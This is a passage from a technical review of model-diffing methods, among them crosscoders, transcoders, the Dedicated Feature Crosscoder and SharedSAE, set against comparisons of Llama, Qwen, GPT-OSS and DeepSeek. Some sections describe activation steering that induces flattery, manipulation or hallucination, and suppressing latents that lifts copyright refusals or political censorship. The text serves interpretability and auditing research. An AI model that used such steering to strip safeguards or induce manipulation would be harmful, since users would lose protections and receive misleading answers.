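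The number of outliers also depends on the layer. Ognev and colleagues looked for tokens whose activations were more than eight times the median size. They found none at 85% depth, but at middle depth they found about 15 in every 100,000 Qwen3 tokens.

In a TopK dictionary for several models, each model's encoder gives every latent a strength, and the latents with the highest totals become active. In Ognev and colleagues' tests with raw activations, Gemma-3 accounted for 93% of the total on average. When they rescaled all the models' activations to the same typical size, its share fell to 7%, while the others each had between 24% and 40%. One model can still have much more influence than another after rescaling because the strengths also depend on what each encoder has learned.

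Their solution is to rescale the strengths as well. If $a_m$ is the list of strengths from model $m$, the active latents are those with the largest entries in

$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}$$

Suppose two models share three latents, only one of which can be active. The latents' strengths are (100, 0, 60) in model A and (0, 1, 0.5) in model B. The raw totals are 100, 1 and 60.5, so the first latent is selected, although model B doesn't use it. If each model's strengths are first rescaled to unit length, the totals are about 0.86, 0.89 and 0.96, and the third latent is selected, the only one both models use.

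Every model's list of strengths then has the same length, so each of the four models has exactly a quarter of the influence. The effect on reconstruction was small. The dictionary's FVE, as a share of what separate SAEs achieved, averaged 0.919 with raw strengths, 0.925 with rescaled activations and 0.930 with rescaled strengths. None of these versions failed the way a plain crosscoder did on Gemma-3, so unequal influence can't be the whole reason it reconstructed that model so badly.

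### Reconstructing activations and tracing computation

Tokens, layers and scale are practical obstacles, and researchers have workable solutions for all three. A dictionary meant to show how a model computes its output depends more fundamentally on the model's design.

The crosscoders described so far only reconstruct activations. Lindsey and colleagues call them *acausal*, because a latent can read layer 10 and help reconstruct layer 2, although layer 10 has no influence on layer 2 when the model processes a token. Acausal crosscoders are adequate for listing what two models represent, but they can't explain how one feature leads to another. In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In a *strictly causal* one, each latent reads one layer and predicts only what the model computes from that point on. *Interactions Between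 Crosscoder Features* (2026) divides crosscoders more simply into causal ones, which predict later layers from earlier ones, and acausal ones, which predict the layers they read.

Lindsey and colleagues also built a version that covers a single feedforward block. Its latents read the residual stream before the block and reconstruct both that activation and the block's output. The latents fell into three groups by decoder length: those present only before the block, only in its output, or in both. The second group shows what the block adds. One latent in the output responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for the individual words. A comparable analysis requires a model with a separate feedforward block.

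The best-developed causal method is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ the output of that layer's feedforward block. The latents' strengths and the predicted output are

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_\ell\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

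where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. A latent that reads layer 3 can contribute to the feedforward outputs of layer 3 and every later layer, with a different decoder vector for each. Unlike an SAE, which returns the activation it receives, the CLT has to predict the result of a computation.

The CLT's predictions can then replace the feedforward blocks. With the largest CLT, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To trace a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the remaining errors and freeze the attention pattern and the denominators used to normalize activations at their values on that prompt. The attention pattern determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. With these fixed, the direct effect of one latent on a later one is the first latent's strength multiplied by the weight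 of their connection. For example, a latent with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 1 to the later latent's input.

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but leaves part of the computation unexplained. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The trace shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the trace failed to show how the model identified 1945 as the right option. The researchers call the traces essentially useless in some cases.

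Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could predict the feedforward outputs perfectly on its training text and still compute them differently from the model. They therefore check traces by changing a latent's strength and seeing whether the original model responds as predicted.

Researchers have since applied the approach to other transformers, mostly with a simpler transcoder that predicts only its own layer's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that also process images. Both papers freeze the attention patterns. The method therefore works on different transformers, but each model needs its own transcoders, and their latents are no easier to match between models than those of separate SAEs.

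A mixture-of-experts model still has a feedforward output for the transcoder to predict, although researchers would also have to freeze or explain the choice of experts. Recurrent models are a bigger problem because they have no attention patterns, and some have no feedforward blocks.

Attention has a reasonable substitute. At each token $t$, the recurrent part of Mamba updates a state $h_t$ from its input $u_t$ and reads out a result $r_t$:

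$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad r_t = C_t h_t$$

Expanding this shows how much each earlier token $s$ contributes:

$$r_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big(C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\big)\, u_s$$

The factor in brackets acts as an attention weight. If all the $B$ and $C$ values are 1 and every $A$ is 0.5, a token two steps back contributes a quarter of its input. *Towards Universality* (2024) cites earlier work that describes Mamba's $B$ and $C$ matrices as a form of implicit attention. The values depend on the text, so a researcher could freeze them for one prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention. Like theirs, the resulting trace would show which tokens mattered but not why.

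The feedforward block is harder to replace because a Mamba block combines information across tokens and transforms it in a single unit. This is why the 130-million-parameter Mamba in *Towards Universality* has 24 layers, twice as many as a Pythia model of similar size. According to *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024), the block splits its input into two branches. One passes through a short convolution, a nonlinear function and the recurrent step. The block then multiplies the result by the other branch, which acts as a gate.

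A transcoder that reads one token's activation couldn't predict the whole block's output, because the output also depends on earlier tokens. Freezing the gate and the nonlinear function as well would make the block linear, but would leave nothing to explain with a transcoder. It might be more promising to train the transcoder to predict only the gate, which depends on the current token, or to build a dictionary for the recurrent state itself, as *WriteSAE* (2026) does.

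A crosscoder that only reconstructs activations doesn't require these choices. Every Mamba block adds its output to a running vector for each token, so the crosscoder can take that vector as input just as it takes a transformer's residual stream.

The table lists what each method needs from the models.

| Method | What researchers must match | Same coordinates needed | Parts each model must have |
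|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, one layer per model | Tokens, layers and scale | No | A vector for each token |
| Crosscoder, many layers per model | Tokens and scale | No | A vector for each token at several layers |
| Difference SAE or latent scaling | Tokens and layers | Yes | A vector for each token |
| Affine map between models | Tokens and layers | No | A vector for each token |
| Matching separate SAEs by activity | Tokens and layers | No | A trained SAE for each model |
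| Concept atlas | Passages and layers | No | Activations for each passage; a labeled SAE for one model |
| Crosscoder on the unembedding | Vocabulary entries | No | An unembedding matrix |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Nothing, since it covers one model | Not applicable | Separate feedforward blocks and attention patterns that can be frozen |

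## What comparisons of two model families have found

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first crosscoder comparisons of language models from different families. One crosscoder compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The other compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's model further. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents, about 200 of them active on a typical token, and was trained on 100 million matched pairs of activations. Half the text came from the web and half from chats. They also redesigned the crosscoder because they expected an ordinary one to miss much of what is specific to one model.

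### Reserving latents for each model

The *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* (DFC) counters the bias towards shared latents by dividing the dictionary before training starts. In the main experiments, 5% of the latents belonged to model A, 5% to model B and the other 90% to both. If $I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$ are the three groups, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

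where the last term brings back latents that have stopped being active.

In a DFC, a latent in $I_A$ is computed only from model A's activation, and its decoder vector for model B stays at exactly zero. Model B's error therefore doesn't depend on that latent, so training never pushes it towards being shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent for a concept specific to model A can still acquire a short decoder vector for model B through an accidental correlation.

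Reserving about 6,550 dictionary entries for each model also protects rare concepts exclusive to that model. These concepts then compete for space only with other uses of the reserved entries, rather than with shared concepts.

The drawback is that the relative decoder norm is uninformative for these latents, because the design fixes it at 1 for every latent in $I_A$ and 0 for every latent in $I_B$. A DFC trained on two identical copies of one model would still have thousands of "exclusive" latents for each copy. If model A has fewer exclusive concepts than reserved entries, training will fill the spare entries with whatever else reduces model A's error, including concepts that model B also has. It is therefore only a hypothesis that a latent in $I_A$ or $I_B$ represents a concept the other model lacks.

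The partitions did not make the dictionary worse by the usual measures. On Llama and Qwen, the DFC and an ordinary crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance in activations. About 5% of latents were inactive in each, and a language model matched descriptions to passages with 88% accuracy for both. But a dictionary with the wrong concepts in its partitions could reconstruct activations just as well.

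### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in Llama or Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on artificial data. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions. The two models shared 1,946 of these, and each had 51 that the other lacked. To imitate models with unrelated coordinates, they applied a random affine transformation to model B's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

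Over five random seeds, the DFC generally recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. It also did better than a crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed. The advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. Crosscoders learn exclusive concepts after a delay, which the DFC shortened. Some delay probably remains because a shared latent still receives a training signal from two models.

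The DFC usually produced more false positives too. Some of its exclusive latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because an auditor can check and discard a false alarm but can't check a difference the tool missed. That is reasonable if each check takes little work, but less so when there are thousands of candidates.

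The artificial data is also easier to compare than real models because a single affine map turns every shared concept in model A into its counterpart in model B. The concept-atlas experiments suggest that this is only partly true of real model families.

### Carrying a personality trait from Llama to Qwen

Before looking for differences, the researchers checked whether the shared latents connected the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and agree too readily, which they had found without the crosscoder, and used the dictionary to translate it into Qwen's activation space.

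The translation starts by finding the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors are most similar to the chosen direction $v^A$. It then averages the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \cos(d_i^A, v^A)\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} \cos(d_i^A, v^A)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of ten latents. If there were only two, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.2, the result would be two-thirds of the first latent's Qwen vector plus one-third of the second's. A last step rescales the result to the length of the original.

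Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did. Directions for two other traits also transferred. An "evil" direction produced bleak, nihilistic answers in Llama and manipulative ones in Qwen, and a "hallucinating" direction made both models invent Nobel Prize winners.

No single latent could have done this, because the closest match to the flattery direction had a similarity of only 0.38. That latent's description mentions emotional language and narcissistic personalities, which fits flattery. Some of the other nine latents, such as one for formal business letters, are harder to connect with it. The published evidence consists of example answers, with no success rate over many prompts. It supports the claim that the shared part of the dictionary corresponds meaningfully across two model families, but it doesn't test whether the exclusive latents are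 exclusive to one model.

### Scoring exclusivity with a separate map

To test that, Jiralerspong and Bricken used stitching, which doesn't involve the dictionary. They trained an affine map between Llama and Qwen, used it to carry a latent's decoder vector to the other model, and steered each model with its version of the vector. Each model answered three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at eleven steering strengths. Anthropic's language model Claude 4.1 Opus then rated the similarity of the two models' changes in behaviour from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The *exclusivity score* is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect doesn't transfer at all scores 5.

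The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type from a DFC and from an ordinary crosscoder, and kept those that were active, had a clear description and visibly changed their own model's answers. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. Exclusive latents received more scores of 5 in the DFC than in the ordinary crosscoder, where many scored 1.

If anything, this comparison favored the ordinary crosscoder, because the researchers took its 500 most extreme latents for each model but drew the DFC's exclusive latents at random. Even those extreme latents had nonzero decoder vectors for both models. The ones on the Llama side had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so a typical latent's decoder vector for Llama was about eight times as long as its decoder vector for Qwen.

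The score is much weaker as a test of single latents. In a random sample of latents with the top score, Llama had ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen had ones for leap years, installing software on Ubuntu and the web framework Django. Both models can surely discuss all these topics. Each may represent them in its own way, but it seems at least as likely that the map handles these directions badly. Chen and colleagues' stitches often failed on less common languages even between two sizes of Gemma.

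The formula may also contain an error. An affine map has the form $T(x) = Wx + b$, so adding a direction $d$ to an activation changes the mapped activation by

$$T(x + d) - T(x) = Wd$$

The offset $b$ cancels out, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula, as written, includes it in the mapped latent, $Wd + b$. If $Wd$ is (1, 0) and $b$ is (0, 3), they would steer the second model along (1, 3), which is mostly offset. Every transferred latent would then push the second model in a similar direction, whatever it represented, and many would look exclusive.

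Whether this matters depends on the size of the offset. In three of the five examples printed in full, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal deadlines. Qwen may break down this way under strong steering, but a shared offset would produce the same repetition. Such an offset would affect both designs, so it probably doesn't explain why the DFC scored higher.

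The judge, a language model, introduces errors of its own. The researchers checked 25 of its ratings by hand. The same model also wrote the latents' descriptions and rated whether their steering effects were clear, so a mistake at one stage could carry over to the next.

### Political, copyright and identity latents

The best-known latent from the Llama and Qwen comparison is one in Qwen that the researchers named "Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment". Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. When the researchers suppressed the latent, Qwen described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths. When they amplified it, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. They also found narrower latents in Qwen for Hong Kong's political status, Taiwan and China's loans to developing countries. Amplifying any of these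 made Qwen bring up official Chinese positions in reply to "What's on your mind?"

Researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect.

All of these latents had an exclusivity score of 5. The researchers also steered the CCP and American exceptionalism latents at a range of strengths on 30 prompts each, and Claude rated the answers. Both latents had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so the test there presumably used a mapped direction and would share the weaknesses of the exclusivity score. The effects in each latent's own model don't depend on a map and are the firmest results in the study.

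To rule out a general latent for propaganda or national pride, the researchers also asked about other countries. Amplifying the CCP latent made Qwen mention the Communist Party in answers about other countries' controversies. Amplifying the American exceptionalism latent made Llama describe the United States when asked to describe China, India or Italy. In the printed examples, this took four to ten times the latent's highest natural value, and some answers became very repetitive. The latent clearly concerns the United States, but such extreme steering is weak evidence of how Llama behaves in normal use.

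The names describe the effects of steering more than the text that activates the latents. According to its description, the CCP latent activates most on text about human rights issues, political dissent and persecution in China. Llama must also represent those subjects. One plausible reading is that the latent detects a sensitive topic, and that Qwen learned in training to respond to it with refusals and official positions.

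The comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's model produced a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made GPT-OSS-20B respond to requests for song lyrics and book passages that it otherwise refused, although most of the text it produced was invented. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The latent therefore controls the refusal, not the model's memory of the text. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political latents because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models, but they did not know about this difference beforehand, which makes it their best example of a discovery.

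Amplifying a second latent in GPT-OSS-20B made the model call itself ChatGPT, but only at strengths where its answers had already started to lose coherence.

DeepSeek's model also had a CCP alignment latent, and steering it worked in both directions without making the answers incoherent. The researchers present this as a replication in a separate model. It is a useful check on the method because both the crosscoder and the comparison model were new. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, so the latent may well have come from Alibaba's training, and the two results aren't independent evidence about Chinese models.

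### Thousands of candidates, eight findings

To find these latents, the researchers had Claude read the descriptions in a long list of exclusive latents and flag any that seemed related to harmful content or worrying behaviour. They then looked for steering effects among the flagged latents.

| | Llama | Qwen3 | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active exclusive latents | 5,178 | 5,929 | 6,532 | 6,505 |
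| With a clear description | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |
| Highlighted for clear steering effects | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The eight highlighted latents are less than 1% of the 1,063 flagged ones, and about one in 2,500 of all latents with a clear description. The researchers chose the clearest cases, so there may be more like them. But they say most exclusive latents don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screen. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) calls the method "not a silver bullet" and notes that the researchers have not yet applied it to frontier models.

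Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics, such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many of these topics appeared in both models' exclusive partitions. For example, Llama and Qwen each had "exclusive" latents for attempts to bypass an AI system's safety rules, although the two models refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that training used spare reserved entries for concepts that both models have. This would be a form of latent decoupling, and reserved entries make it easier because the two exclusive latents don't use any of the shared part of the dictionary.

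The political latents don't fit this pattern. The researchers found no latent for Chinese government positions in Llama's partition and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's, so these latents are less likely to be in their partitions only because there was space to fill.

The flagging step also limits what the method can discover. Training the DFC required no list of suspected differences, but the flagging prompt contained one, which included censorship, deception, prejudice, medical misinformation, violence and a catch-all for any other concerning pattern. Flagging could still have missed an important difference whose description sounded harmless, which is a problem for a method meant mainly to find differences nobody thought to look for.

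Even a correctly labelled exclusive latent does not show what the other model knows. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Llama may understand CCP ideology well. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. The method also does not show whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or the model learned it from its data.

### Different seeds and partition sizes

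Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC on Llama and Qwen three times with 5% partitions, changing only the random seed, and once each with 3% and 1% partitions.

| Latent | Three seeds, 5% partitions | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

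Five other topics, including the origins of COVID-19 and the history of Native Americans, each appeared in only one run. Anthropic cites the five-run figures for the first two latents as a sign that the findings are reasonably consistent. But those runs mix two kinds of variation, and only the three-seed column shows how consistent the results are when a researcher repeats the same procedure.

The matches are also loose, because they pair latents whose descriptions are similar but not identical. The CCP latent's description ranges from Chinese government control in one run to authoritarian and communist governments in general in another.

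This much variation is normal for sparse dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 15% of the labelled latents in its SAEs were stable across seeds after 50 million training tokens, and 76% after a billion. The crosscoders here were trained on 100 million pairs, so longer training would probably make the list of findings more repeatable.

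The variation may also be less serious than it looks. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), individual unstable latents rarely reappear with a new seed, but the sets of directions they span do. The DFC runs may show something similar. One seed had latents for Hong Kong and Chinese lending but none for Taiwan, and another had latents for Taiwan and the South China Sea but none for Hong Kong. Chinese politics was a distinctive area in Qwen in both runs, but it was split into different latents. An auditor should probably trust the area more than any one latent in it.

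The researchers also looked for the same differences in a single run of an ordinary crosscoder. It had a broad latent for authoritarian governments, ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, and none for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that an auditor who read only the top 1,310 latents, the size of a 1% partition, would have missed the authoritarian-governments latent. The 1% DFC has an advantage here, since its reserved entries included both the CCP and the American exceptionalism latents. The advantage is less clear for the 5% DFC, because each of its partitions holds about 6,550 latents and an auditor can't use a ranking by decoder norm to decide where to start.

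### Later uses of reserved partitions

Other researchers have since used the design on vision models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* applies it to DINO and CLIP, with a dictionary whose latents are blocks of several numbers. Half of the 8,192 blocks were shared, and each model had a quarter to itself. On artificial data, features of different models ended up in the same block much less often when the dictionary was partitioned.

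The vision study matches its joint dictionary against a separate dictionary for each model, a check that the language-model comparisons lack. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of the blocks in DINO's own dictionary but only 53% of those in CLIP's. Of the recovered blocks, 73% of DINO's were in the DINO-exclusive partition, while only 33% of CLIP's were in the CLIP-exclusive partition. This may be because CLIP's visual features are largely a subset of DINO's, or because they are harder to recover. If they are harder to recover, the joint dictionary would make CLIP look less distinctive than it is.

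*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) uses a DFC to study tool use that a model learned through reinforcement learning. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder vectors, the DFC's three groups formed separate clusters. Groups of the same size, chosen by decoder length from an ordinary crosscoder, did not separate. The partitions therefore change the directions of the decoder vectors as well as their lengths. But because the clusters come from the design, they can't show that the concepts in them are exclusive to one model.

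That study concerns changes within one model, where Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble. Their preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions produced "mirror" latents, which are near-duplicates in the two exclusive partitions. This complicates one use that Anthropic proposes, comparing an updated model with its predecessor. The post gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. For small changes within one family, there is better evidence for Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder.

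One way to measure false alarms is to run the same analysis where no real difference exists. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language differs between periods and languages, does this. It counts a crosscoder as having separated its conditions only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as a null version. A DFC would need a different measure, because the researcher fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance. One could train it on two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights, and count how many exclusive latents score 5.

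### Comparing outputs instead of activations

A much simpler way to find differences between two models is to give them the same prompts and compare the answers. It needs no access to activations, so it also works for closed models from different companies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this approach on 1,000 prompts from real chats.

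In one version, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the other, a third model with an SAE processes all the answers, and the latents whose activity differs most between the two models' answers become the hypotheses. This SAE describes the text of the answers, not the internals of the models that wrote them.

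A language-model judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of answer pairs in which the judge detects the behaviour, and *accuracy* is the share of those in which the predicted model shows it more. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% (about 17 of the 500 pairs) and an accuracy of 100%.

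The two versions were about equally accurate, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler version detected more tables in the newer release's answers, while the SAE version detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the older model's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

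Other behavioural methods have strengths that the crosscoder comparisons lack. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers at a time and proposes differences between them, and a statistical test on separate prompts confirms or rejects each one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) combines descriptions of a text's content with the probabilities each model assigns to its words to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other, so it doesn't need to compare written answers.

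These methods miss whatever doesn't show in the outputs. Kempf and colleagues included a Gemma model that some of them had trained, in an earlier study, to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Neither version detected the assumption, because it rarely affected the answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it. That possibility is the best argument for crosscoders, but the study did not test one.

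Jiralerspong and Bricken did not run a behavioural method on their four models, though all of their main findings are visible in outputs. GPT-OSS-20B openly refuses requests for song lyrics, so including a few such requests among the prompts would probably have exposed the difference. Questions about Tiananmen Square are rarer in everyday chats, and a thousand prompts might include none. A crosscoder has an advantage here because it can learn a latent from any text about Chinese dissidents, even if nobody asks the model about them. Someone who already suspects censorship can get the same result by asking the model about these topics.

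## Whether one dictionary can serve four model families

Jiralerspong and Bricken redesigned the crosscoder to bring out the differences between two models. Other researchers have instead tried to build a dictionary whose latents mean the same thing in every model, so that one set of labels works for all of them. High agreement between models in such a dictionary would suggest that the models share features, unless the dictionary's training produced the agreement.

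### Forerunners in vision models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one dictionary on three image models: DINOv2 (trained on images alone), SigLIP (trained to match images with captions) and ViT (trained to classify images). Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all three shared the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, one model was chosen at random. Only its encoder determined which latents were active and how strongly, and each of the three decoders then used those latents to reconstruct its own model's activations. A latent therefore reduces the error most if it stands for something that all three models represent.

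Latent strengths computed from any one model reconstructed the other two models' activations better than guessing the average would. Thasarathan and colleagues also scored how evenly the models used each latent, from 0 (one model only) to 1 (all equally). More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1. Another group scored around 0.6, roughly what a latent gets if two models use it equally and the third never does. But two models can use a latent equally often on different images. When a latent was active in DINOv2, it was active in both other models on the same image patch only 27% of the time. For SigLIP and ViT, the figure was about a third. A few latents were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for converging perspective lines and the corners of boxes.

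Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's latents had a close match in an SAE trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. However, two SAEs trained on the same model also differ in many of their latents, and the study did not include such a pair for comparison.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes all the models use the same latents. It adds up the scores that all the encoders give each latent and keeps the latents with the highest totals, a step called *joint selection*. The strength of each latent can still differ between models, and the loss trains each model's strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. The main experiment covered DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of CLIP, another model that matches images with captions.

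To test whether a latent meant the same thing in two models, the researchers compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most strongly in each. The average similarity was 0.80, where 1 means identical labels. It fell to 0.26 when each model selected its own latents, and a universal SAE trained on the same data scored 0.22. Without the loss term for reconstructing other models, the similarity was still 0.73 when the models selected latents jointly, so most of the agreement came from the shared selection.

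Selecting active latents jointly guarantees some agreement between models. Suppose joint selection activates a latent on only 60 images. Each model's top 50 images for that latent must come from those 60, so any two models share at least 40, whatever the latent represents in each.

The comparison may also be unfair to the universal SAE, which explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2 here but 77% in its creators' study. Zhu and Luo (2026) retrained the universal SAE and SPARC on ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. The universal SAE was slightly better at reconstructing a model's activations from that model's own feature strengths (0.61 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect), but SPARC was better at reconstructing them from another model's feature strengths (0.41 against 0.20).

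Zhu and Luo object that both methods align only the numbering of the latents, because each model keeps its own decoder directions. Their alternative gives all models one shared set of directions and each model a private set. They first pass the activations through fixed random projections to give them equal widths. After projection, the same concept points in unrelated directions in different models, so one direction will rarely fit two models, and the shared set may partly consist of separate directions for each. They have not tested the method on language models. Kim and colleagues' solution is more convincing because they learned the maps into a common space before training an SAE there.

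### How SharedSAE selects and compares latents

Ognev and colleagues adapted joint selection to language models in September 2026. They trained their dictionary, SharedSAE, on the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. It has 32,768 latents, 128 of them active on each token, and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The training data came from 3.9 million positions in educational web text where the four tokenizers' windows line up.

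Like SPARC, SharedSAE adds up the models' scores to select one set of active latents for all of them. It first scales each model's list of strengths to length 1, because otherwise Gemma-3's scores would determine almost every selection. The decoders still receive the original, unscaled strengths.

SPARC instead scales each activation to length 1 before encoding it, so its decoder can recover the activation's direction but not its original length. SPARC's average FVE on the four language models was 0.732 when Ognev and colleagues supplied the true length for every token, and 0.643 when they used one typical length per model.

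The selection rule makes the models use the same latents but doesn't make a latent mean the same thing in each. For that, SharedSAE also has to reconstruct each model from the others' strengths. Let $I$ be the set of selected latents, $z_m$ the encoder's scores for model $m$ before ReLU removes the negative ones, and $f_{m,i}$ the strength of latent $i$ in that model. The reconstruction of model $n$ from model $m$ is

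$$\hat{x}_{m \to n} = c_n + \frac{\|z_n\|}{\|z_m\|} \sum_{i \in I} f_{m,i}\, d_i^n$$

The fraction converts strengths from one model's scale to the other's. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss for $N$ models is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{\|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2}{\|x_m\|^2} + \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \neq n} \frac{\|x_n - \hat{x}_{m \to n}\|^2}{\|x_n\|^2}$$

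Suppose two selected latents have strengths of 2 and 1 in Llama, and Gemma's vector of scores is 100 times as long as Llama's. Converting Llama's strengths to Gemma's scale gives 200 and 100. If Gemma's own strengths are 190 and 110, its decoder returns nearly the right activation from the converted values. If they are 0 and 220, because the first latent stands for something else in Gemma, the error is large, and training pushes the two models to use the latents more similarly.

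In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, removing the second half of the loss hardly affected how well the dictionary reconstructed each model from its own strengths: the FVE fell from 94.5% to 94.3% of that of separate SAEs. But the average FVE from another model's strengths fell from 0.602 to 0.042. A joint dictionary can therefore reconstruct several models well even if its latents hardly correspond across them.

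Joint selection requires running all four models even to study one. Under *solo selection*, a single model's scores determine which latents are active. A dictionary trained only with joint selection can do badly under this rule, and in the earlier experiment Gemma-3's FVE was 0.155. Ognev and colleagues therefore let one randomly drawn model select the latents for all four in half of the training steps, which raised Gemma-3's FVE to 0.727.

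### Reconstruction and the crosscoder baseline

The table shows how well each method reconstructed the four models. All the methods had the same number of latents and the same number active per token.

| FVE | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.803 |
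| Universal SAE | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.631 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.251 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.613 |
| Crosscoder | 0.233 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.574 |

SharedSAE's average FVE of 0.803 is 96.6% of what separate SAEs achieved. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions also has little effect on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0 is the effect of substituting the average activation and 1 is no effect, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963. The universal SAE, which has a much simpler training rule, came within about four points of SharedSAE's FVE.

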